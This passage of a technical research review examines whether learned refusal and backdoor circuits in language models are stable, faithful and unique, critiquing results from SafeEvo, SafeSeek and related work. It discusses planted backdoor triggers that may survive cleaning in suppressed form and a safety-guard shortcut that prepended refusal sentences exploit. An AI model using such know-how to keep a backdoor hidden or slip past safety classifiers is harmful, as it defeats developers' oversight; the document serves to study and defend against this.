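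The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. A run that happens to delete all the edited examples, which has probability p^r, gives the same result as before. The edits can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. The component keeps its majority as long as

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5,

which gives r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. For images, the researchers mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so r is 1. For language tasks they deleted up to 99% of the prompts, which raises r to as much as 59.

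The proof guarantees that such edits preserve a component's majority, but not its 95% share, so it doesn't support the paper's description of the whole circuit as unchanged. For example, a component might have 95.1% of the votes at p = 0.6. If someone adds one example, and every run that includes it drops the component, the share falls to 57%. A new search would then abstain, and the component would leave the circuit.

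The large radii for language also call for caution. Those datasets had 100 prompts, so at 99% deletion each run uses one prompt on average, and 37% of runs use none. A component can appear in 95% of runs only if the search also returns it for an empty dataset, or if the procedure discards empty draws, which the derivation does not account for.

The certified circuits performed well on the paper's own measure. For ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, they reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the neurons, while the uncertified method's circuits reached 83% with 70%. But the full model reaches only 78%, so the certified circuits do not reproduce many of its mistakes. The researchers also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that gave every image that label would get a perfect score.

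Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on 100 image classes, and the circuits overlapped by 0.973 on average. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.26 for refusal masks, because every repetition used the same images and underlying scores. The seed changed only which images each run deleted, and most of that variation averages out over 1,000 votes.

### Why a stable circuit can still have rivals

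A certificate describes how the search responds to its data. It doesn't show that the circuit is useful, since an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same 1,000 edges would be perfectly stable. It also doesn't show that a working circuit is the only one. In the toy chat model with two refusal paths, ACDC with a fixed testing order would choose path B in every vote, although path A also works. Similarly, a certificate for the first IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found would not have ruled out their second.

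Voting could damage a learned circuit. If mask training keeps path A in half of the runs and path B in the other half, each path gets 50% of the votes. The procedure then abstains on both, and the final circuit has no refusal path. The strict core in the copying experiments probably failed for a similar reason. Before certifying a refusal mask by voting, a researcher should check that the components that survive the vote still produce refusals.

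Voting would also take much more compute with learned masks. With a score-based method, researchers can store the scores for each example and reuse them, so 1,000 votes take only about 2.4 times as long as one search. With a learned mask, they would have to retrain on every reduced dataset, so at 30 minutes per search, 1,000 votes would take 500 GPU-hours.

### A dataset test for refusal masks

A smaller experiment could measure how much learned refusal masks depend on the data. Researchers could take one safety-trained model and four collections of harmful requests, draw four separate sets of 100 requests from each collection, and train masks with three seeds per set. The 48 searches would take about 24 GPU-hours at the speed of *SafeSeek*. One collection should contain jailbreak versions of the requests in another, so that the two differ in template but not in topic.

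The baseline is the overlap between masks learned from the same prompts with different seeds. If masks from different samples of one collection overlap just as much, the sample matters little. A further drop between collections would show that the circuit depends on the kind of request. These comparisons should change the seed as well as the data, because a shared seed can itself produce agreement. Using 400 prompts per set with the same number of updates would help separate noise from real dependence, since only the noise should shrink with more data. If the search also uses harmless prompts, some runs should use different ones.

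Researchers should then run every mask on the other collections and on harmless requests, and also test the full model on the same prompts with that mask's circuit removed. If a circuit found with plain requests fails on jailbreaks that the full model refuses, that would be much better evidence that the circuit is missing a part than low overlap with other circuits. If circuits with different components all work across the collections, the components that differ are more likely to be interchangeable.

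Comparing each refusal circuit with a mask trained on ordinary instructions would show how much of the circuit is general-purpose. Researchers should then set aside the shared components, remove the rest from the full model, and measure refusal again. If refusal hardly changes, the removed components were not enough to account for it, even if the searches found them consistently.

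## What tests of faithfulness show and what they miss

A search could find the same refusal circuit every time even if that circuit misrepresented how the model refuses. In *SafeEvo*, the circuits from three models refused 100% of the harmful prompts in a dataset that the search had not used, with all other MLP rows set to zero. The full models refused only 48% (Llama-3-8B), 35% (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 16% (Mistral-7B) of the same prompts. The circuits can evidently produce refusals, but they disagree with the full models on 52%, 65% and 84% of the prompts, respectively.

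### A circuit that refuses everything

A network that printed a refusal for any input would also have scored 100%. A common measure of faithfulness exposes the mismatch:

F = (circuit − ablated) / (full model − ablated).

Each term uses the same measure of behaviour, here the refusal rate. "Ablated" means a model with every component switched off. F is 1 when the circuit matches the full model on this measure. If a fully ablated model never refuses, the three circuits have F values of 2.1, 2.8 and 6.4.

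Yu and colleagues trained the circuits to refuse using only harmful prompts, so a circuit that refuses everything would satisfy that part of the loss perfectly. Testing the circuits on harmless prompts would show whether they do this. The researchers used 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, but they report results only for the intact and fine-tuned models, not for the isolated circuits. The intact Llama model refuses 0.8% of these prompts and the intact Qwen model refuses 5.2%, and a faithful circuit should refuse about the same share as its model.

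*SafeSeek* has the same gap, since it also tested its isolated refusal circuits only on harmful requests. It did test its backdoor circuits on ordinary prompts, and they were inactive there. But training had rewarded these circuits for departing from the model's normal answers, so they are not faithful on ordinary prompts either.

Safety circuits are likely to have problems on harmless prompts because circuit searches tend to drop components that work against a behaviour. Conmy and colleagues could not recover the negative name movers in the IOI circuit when they optimised for the logit difference. With KL divergence, they recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. If the loss rewards only refusal, keeping a component that cancels refusal in harmless contexts, like path C in the toy chat model, can only increase the loss.

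The masks in *SafeEvo* cover only MLP rows, so every attention layer keeps running when the circuit runs "alone". In Llama-3-8B, those layers hold about 1.3 billion weights. The test therefore shows that about 1% of the MLP rows can produce refusals when combined with all of the model's attention layers.

According to an appendix, the test used 50 prompts. But a rate such as 48.04% cannot come from 50 prompts, so the main figures may be based on more. Zero failures in 50 prompts would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

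### Removing the circuit and removing random rows

Yu and colleagues also removed each circuit from the full model and tested what was left on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen rows from each weight matrix.

| Model | Refusal: intact | Refusal: circuit removed | Refusal: random rows removed | Harmful answers: intact | Harmful answers: circuit removed | Harmful answers: random rows removed |
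|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

A model that produced gibberish probably wouldn't score this way, because the classifier counts only answers with harmful content. The controls are less uniform than the paper suggests. In Qwen, removing random rows raised the rate of harmful answers by 31 points, more than half of the 56-point rise from removing the circuit.

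The search trained the complement to give harmful answers, so the result is informative only because the HarmBench prompts are new. Random rows are also a lenient control, because no search optimised them. Some of the gap between the circuit and the random rows may arise because the search could select, from about a million rows, the 10,000 that push the model most effectively towards compliance.

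Necessity is also fairly easy to find. If refusal depends on a chain of steps, removing any one step prevents it, so two circuits with no rows in common could both be necessary. Researchers could test this by excluding the first circuit's rows and searching again for a set whose removal makes the model comply.

Each model had only one random mask, which gives no idea of how much random masks vary. A simple statistical test would draw k random circuits and count the number r that do at least as well as the real one. If the real circuit were just another random draw, the probability of it ranking this high would be

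p = (r + 1) / (k + 1).

With one random mask as a control, p cannot fall below 0.5. It takes 19 controls to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. Testing more prompts does not lower this limit, because it only measures the same random mask more precisely.

### The removed set and the kept set

In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues tested necessity on one set of components and sufficiency on another. They abolished refusal in Llama by removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the MLP neurons, whereas the circuit that refuses on its own has 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons. These published densities imply that at least 28 of the 31 removed heads are outside that circuit, and that at least 43% of the circuit's neurons remain in the model that no longer refuses.

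The backdoor circuits differ even more. If the circuit contains a fraction k of all neurons and the researchers removed a fraction r of all neurons to clean the model, then circuit neurons making up at least k − r of the original total remain in the clean model.

| Model and backdoor | Removed to clean the model | Kept as the circuit | Share of the circuit still in the clean model, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
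| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 1.7% | 75% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 1.7% | 92% |
| Llama, wrong label | 0.14% | 8.9% | 98% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 6.8% | 97% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 3.2% | 96% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 0.08% | 1.2% | 93% |

The paper's overlap figures are higher than these minimums. For the refusal backdoor, the circuit and the clean model share 1.70% of all neurons in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen. Allowing for rounding, at least 97% of Llama's circuit and 98% of Qwen's lie inside the clean model, which is supposed to be free of the backdoor. The appendix gives a range of 1.15% to 8.82% of neurons across all the backdoors, which fits the same pattern.

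The overlap in these figures is small only as a share of the whole model, and it could never exceed the size of the backdoor circuit. Yu and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as minimal and as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities. The clean Llama model keeps 99.58% of the neurons, so a random circuit the size of the backdoor circuit would share 1.69% of the whole model's neurons with it. The observed overlap is 1.70%, which shows no separation, even though training penalised every shared neuron.

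The same figures weaken the argument that every rival circuit must share a component with a necessary circuit, because that argument depends on added components never undoing a behaviour. The clean Llama model contains nearly all of a small circuit that gives the planted output on every triggered prompt, but the clean model gives that output on at most 0.4% of them. Either the few missing neurons are critical, or other neurons suppress the backdoor. Running the small circuit without the neurons that the cleaning removed would show which explanation is right. If it still gave the planted output, the clean model would contain a complete backdoor that the rest of the network keeps inactive.

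### Reproducible selections of the wrong rows

Eswar and colleagues tested whether stability can substitute for faithfulness, which would be useful because repeating a search is easier than testing what its result does. They used several methods to rank the rows of Llama-3.1-8B's weight matrices by importance, and set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. To measure stability, they compared the rows each method selected using 8 text samples with those it selected using 128.

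| Method | Overlap between the two selections | Perplexity after removing the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size times input size) | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.73 | 66 |
| LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) | 0.64 | 830 |

The two most reproducible methods ruined the model. Wanda was also the most consistent method across harmful datasets in the study by Li and colleagues, although they applied it to single weights instead of rows. Stability is weak evidence that a method found the right rows, but it is not a bad sign in itself, since integrated gradients is both more reproducible than LRP and less damaging.

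The pattern was similar for refusal. Eswar and colleagues used each method to select rows whose removal should make the instruction-tuned Llama refuse more. Removing the rows chosen by mean activation made it refuse less in every category of harm, and refusal of hateful requests fell from 48.8% to 12.4%. Removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients or LRP raised refusal of hate and crime requests to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of matched harmless prompts.

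The choice of rows within each layer mattered. The model refused 81% of hateful requests with the rows chosen by LRP removed, compared with an average of 27% with the same number of random rows removed from each layer. For crime, the figures were 93% and 26%. The gap was largest for medical requests, at 77% and 0.3%, but that edit removed 10% of the rows and the model could no longer solve school mathematics problems. Each control figure is an average of only three random draws.

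The top 1% of rows from integrated gradients and the top 1% from LRP share about 6% to 11% of their rows (an overlap score of 0.03 to 0.06), roughly ten times the chance level. Eswar and colleagues do not claim that either set is necessary. To call a selection faithful, they require only that its rows work and that random rows from the same layers do not.

Their results also depend heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Results on the ordinary harmless prompts showed almost no sign of this increase.

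### From the first word to the whole answer

Many faithfulness scores measure a single position in the text, usually the one just before the answer begins, but refusal is a property of the whole answer. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) found that measurements at one position and over the whole answer can differ sharply. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through its refusal direction, the difference between the model's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing this direction from every layer suppresses most refusals. To test a circuit, they kept the normal signals on its edges and replaced the signals on all other edges with those from a run with the direction removed.

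They used EAP-IG to build circuits in two ways. The direct method ranks all edges between input and output together. The two-stage method finds one set of edges that builds up the refusal signal by layer 15 and another that turns it into words, then joins the two. The table compares circuits with 10,699 edges each.

| Measure | Two-stage circuit | Direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness at the end of the prompt | 85.6% | 71.1% |
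| Refusal in complete answers, circuit alone | 90.6% | 51.6% |
| Refusal in complete answers, circuit removed | 3.1% | 6.3% |

The full model refused 98.4% of these prompts. A gap of about 15 points in the first-word score corresponded to a gap of 39 points in actual refusals.

A rough calculation explains why. The researchers measured refusal at the end of the prompt in log-odds, where zero means that refusing and complying are equally likely. The average was 4.94 for the full model and −12.64 with the direction removed, a difference of 17.58. If the faithfulness score uses these averages, a score of 71.1% corresponds to

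−12.64 + 0.711 × 17.58 = −0.14,

or about even odds. A score of 85.6% corresponds to 2.41, or a 92% chance of refusing. Both are close to the rates in complete answers. The calculation is only approximate, because it predicts almost no refusals with the direction removed, and the model still refused 31% of the time. But it shows how a circuit could recover most of the score and still lose half of the refusals.

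A circuit can pass a fixed faithfulness threshold and still refuse fewer harmful prompts than the full model. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu follow Hanna and colleagues in calling a circuit faithful if it scores at least 85%. A larger direct circuit, with 21,605 edges forming complete paths from input to output, scored 86.5%. But when generating complete answers, it refused only 12 of 16 harmful prompts, while the full model refused all 16. With only 16 prompts, the circuit's true refusal rate could be considerably higher or lower than 75%.

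Removing either of the two equal-sized circuits nearly abolished refusal, so this test barely distinguished them. The sycophancy experiments show the test's weakness more clearly. Removing a circuit of 9,776 edges cut the model's sycophancy score from 82 to 20, but that circuit alone scored only 27. A circuit can therefore be necessary for a behaviour and still contain too little of the mechanism to produce it. The researchers needed about 100,000 edges for a circuit that came close to the full model, scoring 75 compared with 81.

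The researchers also tested what signal the circuit's edges supply. Removing the 3,000 highest-ranked edges before layer 15 lowered the refusal log-odds from 4.94 to −9.73, while removing three random sets of the same size left them between 4.55 and 4.70. The researchers then restored only the model's activity along the refusal direction at layer 15, and the log-odds returned to 4.10, recovering 94% of the drop. Most of the damage therefore passed through that one direction, which is evidence about the signal the edges supply as well as their importance.

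These circuit tests used harmful prompts, so they might not reveal whether even the two-stage circuit refuses too much. The paper also searched for edges that carry the effect of steering, which means pushing the model's activity along the refusal direction. It cautions that such a circuit may differ from the one the model uses without steering.

### Searching a scrambled network

Masks can make even untrained networks perform tasks, so searching for a mask in a scrambled network is a stricter control than testing a random circuit. The search can still choose any mask, but scrambling has destroyed the original mechanism.

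Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used this control on BERT in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They trained neuron masks and a new output layer for three language tasks. They repeated the training on two randomized copies of BERT, one that kept only the original word embeddings and one with random weights throughout.

| Task | Trained BERT | Layers randomised | Everything randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
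| Labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 93.4% | 87.5% | 71.5% |
| Finding grammatical links between words | 86.9% | 54.3% | 39.8% |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 87.9% | 68.1% | 30.8% |

A mask over layers with random weights identified parts of speech nearly as well as one over the trained model. Most words have a usual part of speech, and the word embeddings identify the word, so the layers have little left to compute. The trained layers made a large difference for grammatical links, which depend on context.

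Refusal could resemble either task, depending on the prompts. If every harmful prompt contains a word like "bomb" and no harmless prompt does, a mask over scrambled layers might learn to react to those words alone. Pairs of prompts that share the alarming word but differ in context would make the task harder to solve this way. Unlike the BERT experiment, refusal searches keep the model's original output layer, which restricts the search.

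The surviving weights were spread evenly across the network in BERT with randomised layers, but were concentrated in particular layers in the trained model, lower ones for parts of speech and higher ones for names. A refusal circuit distributed across layers like one from a randomised model would be suspect, even if it scored well.

Conmy and colleagues applied the control to circuit discovery. They scrambled a two-layer transformer by shuffling the dimensions inside its attention heads, which destroys the computation but preserves the typical size of the activations. They then searched for circuits that matched the original model's predictions on a copying task. Every method did much better on the trained model, but mask learning also made progress on the scrambled one, more with zero ablation than with interchange ablation. They conclude that mask learning is somewhat more prone than ACDC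 to finding circuits that do not exist.

*SafeEvo* and *SafeSeek* both use zero ablation, and neither reports a search on a scrambled model. Scrambling an entire chat model might leave it unable to write a sentence, so failing to find a circuit in it would prove little. For *SafeEvo*'s kind of circuit, researchers could shuffle the rows within each MLP matrix and leave the attention layers intact.

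### How the baseline changes the score

No kind of ablation gives the best circuits for every model. On the Docstring task, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with the same threshold under two kinds of ablation. With interchange ablation, the circuit had 98 edges and scored the right variable name higher by an average of 0.32 logits, compared with 0.48 for the full model. With zero ablation, the circuit had 177 edges and scored a wrong name higher by 2.90. On two small models compiled from written programs, however, ACDC recovered the known circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with interchange ablation.

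The replacement also sets the zero point of the score. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared two-stage and direct circuits, the model still refused 31.3% of prompts after they removed the refusal direction. Relative to that baseline, the direct circuit's refusal rate of 51.6% counts as preserving 30% of the refusals lost when the direction was removed. In another of their experiments, removing the direction left a refusal rate of only 6.3%, and relative to that baseline the same 51.6% would count as 49%. Reporting the raw refusal rates alongside the score avoids this ambiguity.

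Average faithfulness scores can also hide failures on individual prompts. A circuit that doubles the model's logit difference on half the prompts and reduces it to zero on the other half has an average faithfulness of 100%, although it matches the model on none of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes earlier evidence that this happens, and that many published circuits fail strict tests requiring both sufficiency and necessity. Source-level evaluation can hide missing connections.

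### Tests for a refusal circuit

A circuit with 1% of a model's components may be unable to write a good answer to a harmless question when all the other components are set to zero. It could still be a good refusal circuit, because a refusal circuit only has to determine whether the model refuses. Interchange ablation tests this separately from the ability to write an answer. Researchers can take two prompts that differ mainly in whether they are harmful, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a frozen computer process. They then let the circuit carry signals from one prompt while the rest of the model carries signals from the other.

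A faithful refusal circuit should pass the following tests, all on prompts that the search did not use:

1. In the paired-prompt test, the model refuses when the circuit carries the harmful prompt and answers when it carries the harmless one. A circuit that always refuses would fail in the second case.
2. The circuit agrees with the full model prompt by prompt on four groups: harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful requests that it answers, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that sound alarming. With 300 prompts per group and no disagreements, the true rate of disagreement in each group is probably below 1%.
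3. The agreement holds for complete answers. A separate check should confirm that the answers make sense, so that gibberish does not count as either refusal or safety.
4. Removing exactly the same components from the full model abolishes refusal and leaves answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. If the search produces one set to remove and another to keep, each set has to pass both tests.
5. The circuit outperforms at least 99 random circuits with the same number of components in each weight matrix. It also clearly outperforms the best circuit that the same search finds in a scrambled copy of the model.
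6. The results survive a change of ablation. Where zero and interchange ablation disagree, the researchers should report both and say what each circuit still receives from the rest of the model.

A refusal circuit that passes tests of faithfulness will probably be larger than the published ones, because it has to include both the components that cause refusal and those that prevent it. In the string-editing model that Mondorf and colleagues studied, the last small gains in faithfulness nearly doubled the size of the circuit, and the increase may be at least as large for refusal.

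## Which safety claims a learned circuit can support

Which tests matter for a learned circuit depends on the safety claim. A developer who deletes neurons to disable a backdoor needs to show that the deletion works, but not how the backdoor worked. Monitoring those neurons for signs of the backdoor requires much stronger evidence, because the monitor will miss the behaviour if the model can produce it some other way.

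### Five claims and what they require

Claims about safety circuits range from a report of one experiment to a prediction about how a model will behave after further training. The table orders five of them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Sufficiency | Necessity | Stability | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing these parts changes the behaviour | no | only if the edit is a removal | no | no |
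| The model uses these parts | no | usually | no | no |
| This is how the model does it | yes | yes | yes, apart from interchangeable parts | no |
| Nothing else in the model does it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Watching or freezing these parts will keep the model safe | yes | yes | yes, even as the model changes | yes, and more |

The usual evidence that a model uses certain parts is that removing them changes its behavior much more than removing the same number of random parts. But the toy chat model uses both of its refusal paths, and removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher would have to measure each path's contribution in the intact model. Showing that a circuit can perform a task on its own is weak evidence that the model uses it, since a mask can make even an untrained network perform a task.

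A researcher can claim that a circuit is how the model refuses only if one set of parts is both sufficient and necessary for refusal, the circuit answers the prompts that the full model answers, and someone can describe the circuit's steps. The claim can still hold if repeated searches return different parts, as long as those parts are interchangeable.

The claim that nothing else does it rests on failed searches for a rival, because stability alone doesn't rule one out.

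Even a unique circuit would not guarantee safety. Suppose a developer freezes both refusal paths in the toy model and fine-tunes the rest. Training can still strengthen path C, which cancels refusals in harmless contexts, until the path cancels them everywhere. The model would then answer harmful requests even though no weight in the refusal paths had changed. Training that changes earlier layers also changes the inputs to the frozen parts.

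### A backdoor removed before deployment

The refusal backdoor that Yu and colleagues removed from Llama in *SafeSeek* is an example of how much the evidence for the five claims can differ. After the deletion, the trigger worked on only 0.4% of unseen prompts. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, so this was probably a single success, and the true rate is probably below about 2%. This is enough evidence to claim that the edit works against this trigger on similar prompts.

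The return of normal answers to triggered prompts is also good evidence that the backdoored model used at least some of the deleted neurons.

If deleting a set of neurons disables a backdoor, that is weak evidence about how the backdoor works. The model has to recognise the trigger phrase, carry that information forward and write the refusal, and a deletion at any of these steps would disable the backdoor. A researcher could copy the neurons' activity from a triggered prompt into a run without the trigger. If the model then refuses, their activity is enough to set off the backdoor. If it answers normally, the neurons may only support other parts that set it off.

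If a second circuit for the same trigger had been active already, or had become active as soon as the first was deleted, the trigger would still have worked and the test would have detected it. The test would miss a circuit that responds only to a variant of the trigger, such as a misspelling, or one that other neurons suppress. Suppression is a realistic possibility here because the cleaned model still contains about 97% of the small circuit that produces the planted refusals on its own. Later fine-tuning might weaken whatever keeps that circuit inactive.

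A developer could test whether any of a backdoor remains after removal by fine-tuning the cleaned model and a copy that never had the backdoor on the same handful of triggered examples. If the cleaned model learns the backdoor much faster, some of it probably survived.

Researchers could also test whether a search can find a second circuit at all. They could train the same backdoor into two copies of a clean model, changing only a separate set of neurons in each copy, and then add both changes to the clean model. After checking that each change works alone, they would have a model with two known routes from trigger to output.

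The deletion does not make the deployed model safe. In Llama, the trigger for harmful compliance still worked on 5.5% of unseen prompts afterward. If attempts are independent, an attacker who knows the trigger and tries ten requests has a 43% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Training the masks also requires the trigger and the planted output, so a developer cannot use the method against an undiscovered backdoor.

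### Training only the circuit

Most published uses of safety circuits depend only on the claim that changing the circuit changes the behaviour. In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues used refusal circuits to choose which weights to train. They found a circuit in each model before safety tuning, then used LoRA to train the model on examples of refusals, multiplying each update by the mask so that only the circuit's rows could change. For comparison, they trained an equal number of random rows.

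The table gives attack success rates on 159 HarmBench requests, with averages and standard deviations over four training seeds. The starting rates come from a separate run and differ slightly from those in the removal experiment.

| Model | Before tuning | Circuit rows tuned | Random rows tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 5.5% ± 3.3 | 20.3% ± 6.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 11.3% ± 5.5 | 19.8% ± 3.4 |
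| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 5.4% ± 2.4 | 12.6% ± 7.0 |

Tuning the circuit worked better on average in all three models. Yu and colleagues report confidence intervals that exclude zero, but they calculated them by resampling the prompts, which ignores variation between training runs. Measured against the variation between runs, the difference is about 4.3 standard errors for Llama, 2.6 for Qwen and 2.0 for Mistral. With four runs per group, the Llama result is clear, the Qwen result is borderline, and the Mistral difference could be chance.

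A larger comparison on Llama also favours the circuit. The circuit's worst run had an attack success rate of 8.8%, while the best of 18 random runs had 11.3%. However, all the circuit runs tuned the same circuit. If the random runs used 18 different sets of rows, one circuit beat 18 random sets, which gives p = 1/19, or about 0.05.

The gain was less consistent with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of safe and harmful answers. In single runs, Mistral's attack success rate was 7.6% with the circuit and 37.7% with random rows. Qwen's was zero with either, but the circuit version refused 17.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8.0% for the random-row version.

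Tuning only the circuit never lowered scores by more than 1.4 points across three ability tests and both kinds of training. But tuning random rows never lowered them by more than 2.4 points, so ability is probably preserved largely because few weights change, whichever they are. Ordinary LoRA training on refusals lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 4.6 points and made it refuse 18.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% when only the circuit changed.

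Training the circuit on refusals worked well for HarmBench requests but did little for the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest, which are worded to resemble the benchmark's harmless ones. The circuit-tuned Llama still gave harmful answers to 62.0% of these prompts, compared with 64.5% for the original model and 50.5% after ordinary LoRA training. Training the circuit therefore did not make the model safe in general.

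In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues used a similar method to remove Llama's refusal backdoor. They trained only the backdoor circuit on clean data, leaving 98% of the parameters unchanged. The trigger's success rate fell to zero, but ordinary LoRA training achieved the same result, with almost the same GSM8K scores (68.4% and 68.8%). They don't report tuning random neurons for comparison, so it is unclear whether the choice of circuit mattered.

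They also fine-tuned the models to be more helpful, which often weakens refusal. The share of harmless responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 94.5% to 93.8% with their method and to 89.8% with ordinary training. This could be evidence that freezing a safety circuit preserves refusal, but the paper describes the experiment in two incompatible ways. Its abstract describes excluding the circuit from training, while its method section describes training only the circuit. If only the circuit changed, refusal may have survived simply because most of the model stayed the same.

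### Removing a shortcut from safety classifiers

Feng and colleagues used learned masks to repair safety guards, classifiers that label a chatbot's responses as harmful or harmless. Some guards rely on a shortcut and may label a harmful response harmless if someone adds a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to it.

The training data likely explain this. In WildGuardMix, a common training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on these data, changed its verdict on 37.7% of harmful responses when the researchers added at least one of three refusal sentences at the start. Adding unrelated or neutral sentences changed its verdict on only 0.7%.

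Each guard had its own learned mask. The components the mask kept had to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, while the components it left out had to reproduce the mistakes caused by the added sentence. The left-out components, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the heads and neurons, were then permanently removed.

Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Mask training placed the sentences only at the start of a response, but the failure rate also fell, from 12.2% to 2.8%, when the sentence came at the end. On Aegis2, a separate dataset, the failure rate with the sentence at the start fell from 20.4% to 4.1%. Average F1, which combines the share of harmful responses a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, hardly changed on WildGuardMix's test set (75.3% before, 75.0% after).

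Part of the improvement may come from the guards becoming more likely to flag any response as harmful. Their average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. For the smallest LlamaGuard3 model, the published F1 and recall imply that precision fell from about 70% to 56%. A fair control would make the original, unmasked guard equally likely to flag responses, then repeat the test.

This repair does not require the circuit to be unique. If other components also carry the shortcut, they will cause some of the failures that remain after the removal. One of the seven guards still failed on 11.7% of harmful responses, so either the mask missed some of the shortcut in that guard or removing more would have damaged its normal verdicts.

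### Whether a different set of parts works as well

None of these experiments tunes or removes a second, low-overlap circuit for the same behaviour. *SafeEvo* came closest to being able to do this, since its independent searches found refusal circuits with an average overlap of 0.26, but Yu and colleagues tuned only one circuit per model.

An experiment with attribution scores is the nearest substitute. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used EAP-IG to rank components in each MLP block and selected the top few percent. They trained two copies of the model on harmful prompts, changing only the weights of those components. One copy learned to refuse and the other to comply. They then added the difference between the copies to the original weights θ₀:

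θ′ = θ₀ + α · (θ_refuse − θ_comply),

where α sets the strength of the edit. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the lowest-ranked components. In the table, each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Category of harm | Gemma-3-4B, top-ranked | Gemma-3-4B, lowest-ranked | Llama-3.2-3B, top-ranked | Llama-3.2-3B, lowest-ranked |
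|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2%, 1.2% | 91.0%, 12.8% | 80.4%, 1.8% | 91.2%, 23.8% |
| Hate | 86.4%, 1.0% | 89.2%, 1.6% | 79.2%, 1.0% | 59.0%, 1.2% |
| Health | 47.2%, 1.0% | 82.8%, 36.4% | 34.4%, 3.4% | 21.0%, 1.3% |
| Legal | 24.4%, 2.8% | 82.0%, 37.6% | 27.8%, 4.8% | 7.6%, 0.2% |
| Sexual | 93.8%, 4.6% | 84.6%, 15.4% | 52.0%, 6.2% | 12.8%, 1.0% |

For hateful requests in Gemma, the lowest-ranked components worked about as well as the circuit, though the two sets had no components in common. In most other cases, the lowest-ranked components caused either far more refusals of harmless prompts or fewer refusals of harmful ones. The ranking therefore helps, but an edit can sometimes succeed without it. A better comparison would adjust α until both edits refused the same share of harmless prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues used a single random seed and acknowledge that redundant pathways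 may remain.

The missing experiment for learned masks would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tune two of Llama's low-overlap refusal circuits, A and B, using the same data and several seeds for each. Separate runs would tune only the rows that A and B share, an equal number found only in A, and an equal number found only in B. A mask trained for an unrelated behaviour, such as answering in French, could serve as a control. If tuning its rows worked as well as tuning A or B, the advantage over random rows would come from choosing influential rows, whether or not they had anything to do with refusal.

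If tuning A and tuning B lower the attack success rate equally well, a developer could tune whichever circuit the search returned, even though it isn't unique. But neither set of rows could then count as *the* mechanism of refusal, although the two might still take part in a common computation. If tuning works only on the rows they share, those rows are the better candidate for a core.

Non-uniqueness would be more of a problem for monitoring or freezing a circuit. A monitor on circuit A could miss a change in circuit B, and fine-tuning could weaken refusal by changing parts of the model outside A, even if A is frozen. A monitor might also need updating if the circuit drifts during safety training, as it seemed to in *SafeEvo*.

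### How much weight researchers give to circuits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability research for AI safety. It describes strict necessity and sufficiency as hard to achieve because many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. Parts outside a circuit may handle unusual inputs even when the circuit contains the main mechanism.

They propose judging an explanation on five dimensions. These are the accuracy of its importance scores, how much of the behaviour it covers, its stability, its causal validity, and whether people can understand and use it. Causal validity includes necessity, sufficiency and specificity, which is the size of an edit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. For the removal of Llama's refusal circuit in *SafeSeek*, with three ability tests as the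 other behaviours, specificity would be

96.1 / (96.1 + 5.5 + 2.9 + 1.8) = 0.90.

The heads-only mask would score 0.76. Adding another test can't raise such a score but may lower it, so these scores are comparable only between papers that test the same behaviours.

The survey's standards are stricter than those of most safety-circuit papers. They call for several seeds, changed settings, paraphrased prompts and random controls of matched size. But uniqueness is not one of the five dimensions, and a high stability score does not show that a circuit is unique. Barez and colleagues also caution that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources.

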